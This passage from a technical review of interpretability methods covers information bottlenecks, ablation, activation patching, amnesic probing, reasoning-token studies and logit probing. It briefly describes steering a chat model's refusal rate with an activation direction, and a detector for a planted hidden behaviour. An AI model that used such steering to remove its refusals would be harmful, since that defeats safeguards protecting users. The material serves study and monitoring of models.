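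Murphy trained models with different values of β to sort photographs into 100 classes. Accuracy was 69.2% with the attention blocks removed, so that each patch contributed to the prediction independently, and 78.2% with the unmodified transformer. Allowing about one nat of information for every ten patches added 1 to 2 percentage points, and allowing about one nat per patch added roughly another 2. Over much of the range, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the information. With β at zero, accuracy came within about a point of the unmodified transformer's. These amounts of information are upper bounds, so the true values are probably lower.

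At high prices, most heads shut down. Murphy counts a head as active if it sends more than 0.01 nats to at least one patch in the validation images:

| β | Active heads |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36 |

The only active head at β = 10 uses essentially one number, so its message to a patch is a positive or negative value. The message takes less than 0.5 nats for 99% of patches. Murphy examined the patches with the most extreme messages and found that those with strongly negative values often belonged to repeated patterns. The head seemed to mark patches that resemble others in the same image.

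To test this, Murphy took 1,024 randomly chosen patches and pasted copies of each elsewhere in its image. As the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64, the head's message shifted further in the negative direction. One of the active heads at β = 4 responded the same way, but another did not. Models trained from three random starting points at β = 10 each had a head that appeared to respond to repetition.

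The bottlenecks also make heads in different networks comparable. Let P be the identity of a patch, and let U and V be the messages that two heads send to it. Since the noise in the two bottlenecks is independent,

I(U;V) = I(P;U) + I(P;V) − I(P;U,V)

The researcher knows the distribution of each message, so every term on the right is an average that can be estimated from samples without training a critic. Murphy used 20 million samples and scaled the results from 0 for unrelated heads to 1 for heads that treat all patches identically. The active heads of the three β = 10 models matched closely, which the copying experiment alone could not have shown.

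Murphy used the information bound to determine where to look and how much there was to explain, but still needed example images and an experiment to find out what the messages meant. This approach worked because there was so little to explain, and Murphy acknowledges a wide gap between these sparse models and those that approach full accuracy. Each setting of the information penalty requires training a new model, here for 1,000 epochs.

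### Bottlenecks in a frozen language model

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, left the network's weights alone. They wanted to find circuits in GPT-2, meaning the small set of components that performs a particular task. They replaced each attention head's activation T with a mixture

gT + (1 − g)N

where N is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the head's usual activations. The gate g lies between 0 and 1, and each head has its own. Only the gates are trained. The objective keeps the model's output close to the original while charging for the information that the gates let through, and the heads with the highest gates form the circuit.

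With the noise distribution as the reference, the average cost for each number in the activation is

−ln(1 − g) − g(1 − g) nats

The bound is 0 nats for a closed gate, 0.44 at g = 0.5, 2.2 at g = 0.9 and 4.6 at g = 0.99. It becomes infinite at g = 1, where the head is deterministic again. If the activations are Gaussian, the true information at g = 0.5 is 0.35 nats, so the bound is about 0.1 nats too high. For a whole set of components, Bian and colleagues print a formula that doesn't follow from the one for a single component, because it moves sums inside the logarithm and the squares. If their code uses that formula, the penalty is not the bound.

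Bian and colleagues tested the method on two tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out. In one, the model reads a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to" and should continue with "Anna". The method recovered the known heads better than three alternatives. In the other, the model completes the final year of a war and must choose one later than the starting year. On this task, an older method called ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, recovered the known heads better. When Bian and colleagues selected connections between components instead of whole heads, their method outperformed the alternatives on both tasks.

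It isn't clear how much of this success comes from measuring information. On the sentence task, removing the information penalty from training made the results only slightly worse, while removing the term that preserves the model's output made them much worse. The main advantages may be that the method adjusts all the gates together and doesn't need a specially altered input for each task during training.

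### Which network the numbers describe

Most people want to explain ordinary transformers, but Murphy's results describe transformers trained with a penalty on communication. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two kinds work alike, since two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. Some of Murphy's findings persist as the penalty shrinks. The repetition signal reappears in the models at β = 4 and β = 1, but more weakly, and at β = 1 it belongs to one of 14 active heads. An unrestricted transformer might spread the same signal over many heads or hardly use it.

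Murphy sees the constraint as an advantage because it makes models easier to analyse, and doubts that bottlenecks added after training are faithful to the original model. Even Gaussian noise with the right mean and variance can produce activations that never occur in a frozen network's normal use, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it usually works.

The measurement also means something different in GPT-2, which has no noise of its own. Murphy's bound limits what the heads actually transmit, while a gate in GPT-2 shows only how much noise can be added to a head before the output changes, given the settings of the other gates. If two heads carry the same information, keeping one and filling the other with noise usually gives a lower loss, so the circuit can omit a head that the original model relies on.

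Which problem is worse depends on the purpose. Someone who can choose which model to deploy could train one with bottlenecks and explain that one, but would lose some accuracy. Someone who has to explain an existing model can use either kind of bottleneck only to generate hypotheses, and then has to test them on the original model. Murphy's copying experiment would be easy to repeat on the heads of the unmodified transformer, and finding a head that responded to repetition would be better evidence than a similar accuracy score.

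## Whether the network uses the information it carries

A layer in an ordinary network can carry information that nothing later in the network uses, because no penalty discourages it. An inserted bottleneck that does penalize information tends to pass on only what lowers the task loss.

Suppose a unit T outputs 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and half of the texts are French. The mutual information between T and whether a text is in French is then 1 bit, the highest it could be. But if every weight leading out of the unit is zero, setting T to 0 for every text doesn't change the network's output.

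This happens because I(T;Y) depends only on the inputs and on the part of the network that computes T, so changing every weight after T would not alter it. Measuring the information between T and the network's output also fails to show whether the network uses T. If a second unit also detects French and the output depends only on that unit, T carries 1 bit about the output without influencing it.

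### What an intervention adds

To find out whether T matters, a researcher has to change it while keeping the input fixed and see how the output changes. The simplest intervention is ablation, which usually means setting a unit to zero, but it can also mislead. In the small networks below, Y is 1 for half of the inputs, and an answer unit should output 1 exactly when Y is 1. The answer unit adds up the values it reads and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold.

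| Ablated unit | What else the answer unit reads | Threshold | Information about Y | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Y | nothing | 0.5 | 1 bit | 50% |
| Copy of Y with zero outgoing weight | another copy | 0.5 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Copy of Y | another copy | 0.5 | 1 bit | 100% |
| Unit that always outputs 1 | a copy of Y | 1.5 | 0 bits | 50% |

Removing either the zero-weight copy or the redundant copy leaves performance unchanged, but the network uses only the redundant one. Removing the other copy while keeping T distinguishes the two cases, because accuracy falls if the network doesn't use T and stays at 100% if it can use T instead. In a real network, many components may carry copies of the information, and nobody can test every combination of them. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance doesn't show that information is unused.

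In the last row, the ablated unit carries no information about anything, but the answer unit can't reach its threshold without it. Setting the ablated unit to zero creates a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing it with its average value avoids this problem and would change nothing here.

Researchers can also use activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input. They run the network on an input that has the property, save part of a layer's representation, and insert it while the network processes an input that lacks the property. If the output shifts towards the property, the network can use what they inserted. Unlike erasure, which tests whether the network needs the information, patching tests whether the information is enough to change the behaviour.

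Barez and colleagues describe a related test on chat models. Researchers average a layer's activations over requests that the model refuses, subtract the average over requests it answers, and then add the resulting direction to the activations or remove it from them. Either change can greatly affect how often the model refuses. But the intervention may alter several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

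### Amnesic probing

A property can be spread over a whole layer, so ablating single units may miss it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased properties from BERT's activation vectors instead. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, took its direction w, and removed that direction from every vector h:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Another probe can often find the same property in the remaining directions, so they repeated both steps until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

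Removing hundreds of directions would lower BERT's accuracy whatever they encoded, so a control experiment removed the same number of random directions. These are the results for the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
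|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but not needed. Probes identified them far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used them in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries layer by layer, erasing them in the middle layers affected prediction most.

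For parts of speech, erasure did much more damage than random removal. In a further control, the researchers gave the correct tags back as an extra input and retrained the last step. With 12 tags, accuracy returned to 97.3%, so the loss came mainly from the missing tags. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors at random did almost as much damage as erasing the relations.

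Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance for the task. They report a rank correlation of 8.5, which must be in hundredths, since the table's figures give 0.09. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be significant. The damage from erasing a property also exactly follows the number of directions removed, from 738 down to 22. If we rank the properties by how much more damage erasure did than random removal, the correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.6, which is still not significant. The phrase boundaries show that high probe accuracy doesn't have to mean the network uses a property, but six properties are too few to show that accuracy and use are unrelated in general.

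The method also erases only information that linear probes can detect. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points. The information had remained in a form that linear probes couldn't detect, and later layers made it detectable again. In the earlier four-value example, where a linear probe extracts nothing, amnesic probing would stop immediately and leave the full bit in place.

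### Information peaks in reasoning

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) both measured mutual information and intervened in language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They studied QwQ-32B and five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They measured the mutual information between the last-layer activation vector at each token of the reasoning and the vector that the same model produced when it read the correct answer.

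They used HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence, as a substitute for mutual information, on 100 competition problems from MATH. A token counted as a peak if its score was above

Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the scores for that problem. Peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens, depending on the model, and occurred at irregular intervals. Models without the reasoning training had lower average scores and weaker peaks. The average length was between 490 and 512 tokens for every reasoning model, which suggests a limit of 512, so the study may have covered only the start of longer solutions.

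The model turns each last-layer vector into its next token, so Qian and colleagues could decode the most likely word at each peak. Common words included "So", "Hmm", "Wait", "Let" and "Okay", which they called thinking tokens. The list varied between models, and in QwQ-32B, "To", "the", "we" and "Let" were more frequent.

The scores probably don't measure information about the answer. Mutual information describes how two variables vary together over many cases, but each curve in the study follows a single problem, whose correct answer is fixed and so has no entropy. The HSIC formula also needs many pairs of vectors, but one problem supplies only one answer vector and one activation vector per token, and Qian and colleagues don't explain what the pairs were. With the kernel they describe, their formula can't give a value above 1, yet the average scores for three of the reasoning models were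 between 3.3 and 4.0. They must have rescaled the scores or used a different formula.

The scores may mostly reflect how similar two vectors are. After processing a complete answer, a model probably predicts the start of a new sentence, as it does just before writing "So" or "Wait", and this alone could make the vectors similar. Comparing each step with the answer to a different problem would test this. If the peaks remained, they would not depend on the correct answer.

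Qian and colleagues also prove that more mutual information allows fewer errors:

error probability ≤ ½ [H(Y) − I(Y; T₁,…,Tₙ)]

where Y is the correct answer and T₁ to Tₙ are the activation vectors for the whole text. The proof assumes that the prediction is the best one anybody could make from those vectors. If the vectors identify the question, and the question has one correct answer, then I(Y; T₁,…,Tₙ) equals H(Y) and the bound is zero. A real model can still get the answer wrong, because it may not be able to work out what its activations determine.

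### What banning "Wait" shows

Qian and colleagues intervened by setting the probability of some thinking tokens to zero, so that the model couldn't write them. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell significantly, while banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little or no effect. The decline was uneven, and banning more thinking tokens sometimes improved accuracy. They noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead.

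The comparison is weaker than it looks because these models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, most of them rare, so banning a few at random will hardly affect a mathematical solution. Words such as "So" and "Let" are common in these solutions, so a fairer control would ban equally common words with low scores.

The test also bans words but leaves the high-scoring vector unchanged, because the model has already computed that vector by the time it chooses "Wait". The experiment shows that the models reason worse without certain words. Showing that they use information in the peak vectors would require erasing or replacing part of those vectors.

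Another of their experiments does change the vectors. Whenever the model wrote a thinking token, they passed the activations through one of its layers a second time. This raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 30 competition problems of the 2024 AIME by a relative 20%, a gain of at most five problems. The list of words again triggered the change, because the score depends on the correct answer, which is unknown when the model is solving a new problem. The estimated values helped to choose the words, but neither result depends on those values being mutual information.

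Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, chose words to ban by looking at which ones QwQ-32B used most often around breaks in its reasoning. They banned "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively" and similar words, including spelling variants. QwQ-32B's accuracy went from 73.3% to 71.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 66.7% to 68.0% on the 2025 one, with 16% and 31% fewer tokens, respectively. Two other text models gave similar results, but one model that reasons about images lost between 1.8 and 7.3 percentage points on four benchmarks.

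The two studies may not contradict each other. Only five of the 15 thinking tokens that Qian and colleagues list for a further experiment are among the words that Wang and colleagues banned. The others include "So", "Since", "Therefore" and "If", which are hard to do without in a mathematical argument. The models were also trained differently. Most of Qian's had learned from another model's outputs, whereas Wang's text models had been trained with reinforcement learning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) likewise argues that thinking tokens can lead a model to check the same thing repeatedly. The idea that "Wait" itself is crucial therefore has little support.

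*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) applied the peak method to three of the same models and had to set the kernel width separately for each architecture to avoid losing the signal. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had peaks in 87% to 97% of problems in each of the four subjects tested. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had them in 63% of mathematics problems, 1.5% of common-sense questions and no logic problems. Part of this difference may come from the kernels or from text length, since the Qwen model wrote at most 512 tokens and the Llama model up to 4,096. Either way, the peaks are not a reliable feature of reasoning across models and subjects.

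### Information that reaches the output unused

Even a language model's logits, the scores it gives to every token in its vocabulary before choosing one, can carry information that its answer doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word reply on whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The answer needs only the logits for "Yes" and "No".

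They used 2,400 computer-generated scenes of simple objects, as well as everyday photographs, and added varying amounts of noise to the images. Then they trained linear probes to predict properties of the image from the model's hidden activations and from different numbers of its top logits. These are the results for LLaVA-7B, where L is the number of layers in the model, between 30 and 40:

| What the probe sees | Object's material | Object's size | Error in the number of other objects |
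|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Top 2 logits | 52% | 55% | 1.78 |
| Top L logits | 67% | 70% | 1.37 |
| Top 15L logits | 74% | 83% | 0.87 |
| Best hidden layer | 80% | 85% | 0.66 |

Some questions mentioned the object's material or size, so part of the accuracy may come from the question. But probes also recovered these properties, less accurately, when the question left them out. In the photographs, the top 10L logits of the same model revealed whether a person was present with 92% accuracy, although the question was about something else. About half of the photographs included a person, so those logits carried at least 0.6 bits about whether one was present.

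Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final vector, so several hundred logits give several hundred different measurements of that vector. A property can be missing from the logits only if the final vector has lost it or if none of those sums happens to depend on it. Training the model to give a correct one-word answer does little to remove such a property.

Fedzechkina and colleagues report that the unneeded properties don't in practice change the probability of "Yes" or "No", but that strong noise makes the models switch from "Yes" to "No". Their figures don't support their claim that probes can predict noise accurately from the top two logits. For LLaVA-7B, the squared error for the noise level was 0.77, against a baseline of 1.00, and accuracy for the type of noise was 49%, against 33% for guessing. So noise was hard to predict from the two logits that decide the answer,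 even though it changed the answer, while the unneeded properties were easy to predict from a few dozen logits.

For privacy, it makes no difference whether the model uses the information. Many commercial services reveal the top 20 logits, and probes that saw only those logits still predicted the object's size with 71% accuracy. Performance levelled off at around 5,000 queries, but 100 were enough to beat chance. Information can also be useful for monitoring even if the model does not use it. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector that recognised, almost without error, when a planted hidden behaviour was active, although nobody had shown that the model acted on the direction the detector measured.

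### Combining a measurement with an intervention

To support a claim that a network uses information, the measurement and the intervention should target the same part of the network and test the same property on the same inputs. Qian's measurement was of vectors and the intervention was on words, so the intervention doesn't confirm the measurement.

Suppose a network predicts a film's star rating from a review, and a probe shows that one of its layers carries at least 0.9 bits about whether the review is positive. A researcher erases the directions that encode sentiment, then trains the strongest available probe on what is left. If this second probe still extracts 0.8 bits, an unchanged rating is very weak evidence that the network doesn't use sentiment, because the network may be able to use the remaining information too. If the second probe extracts almost nothing and the predicted ratings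 become much worse, while erasing the same number of random directions hardly affects them, there is good evidence that the network relied on what was erased. The second probe is necessary because the change in output alone doesn't show how much of the information was erased.

The researcher can then patch activations from positive reviews into negative ones. If the network relies on sentiment, the predicted ratings should rise, and patching in the other direction should lower them. This test is more demanding than checking whether accuracy falls, since almost any damage to a network can make it less accurate.

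Positive results on both tests would show that the layer carries information about sentiment and that the output depends on the part of the layer that the probe read, but not that the network responds to sentiment itself. Suppose the layer records only whether a review contains the word "great", and this agrees with the sentiment in 90% of reviews, with errors equally common in both directions. The layer then carries 0.53 bits about sentiment, and erasing the record changes the ratings, but the network has only detected a word. Testing the network on negative reviews that contain "great" and positive ones that don't would show whether it responds to the word or the sentiment.

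The number of bits also doesn't predict the size of the effect. A unit with 1 bit of information about sentiment may have a much smaller outgoing weight than a unit with 0.1 bits. Neither result shows how the later layers turn sentiment into a rating, or whether they would do the same for restaurant reviews.
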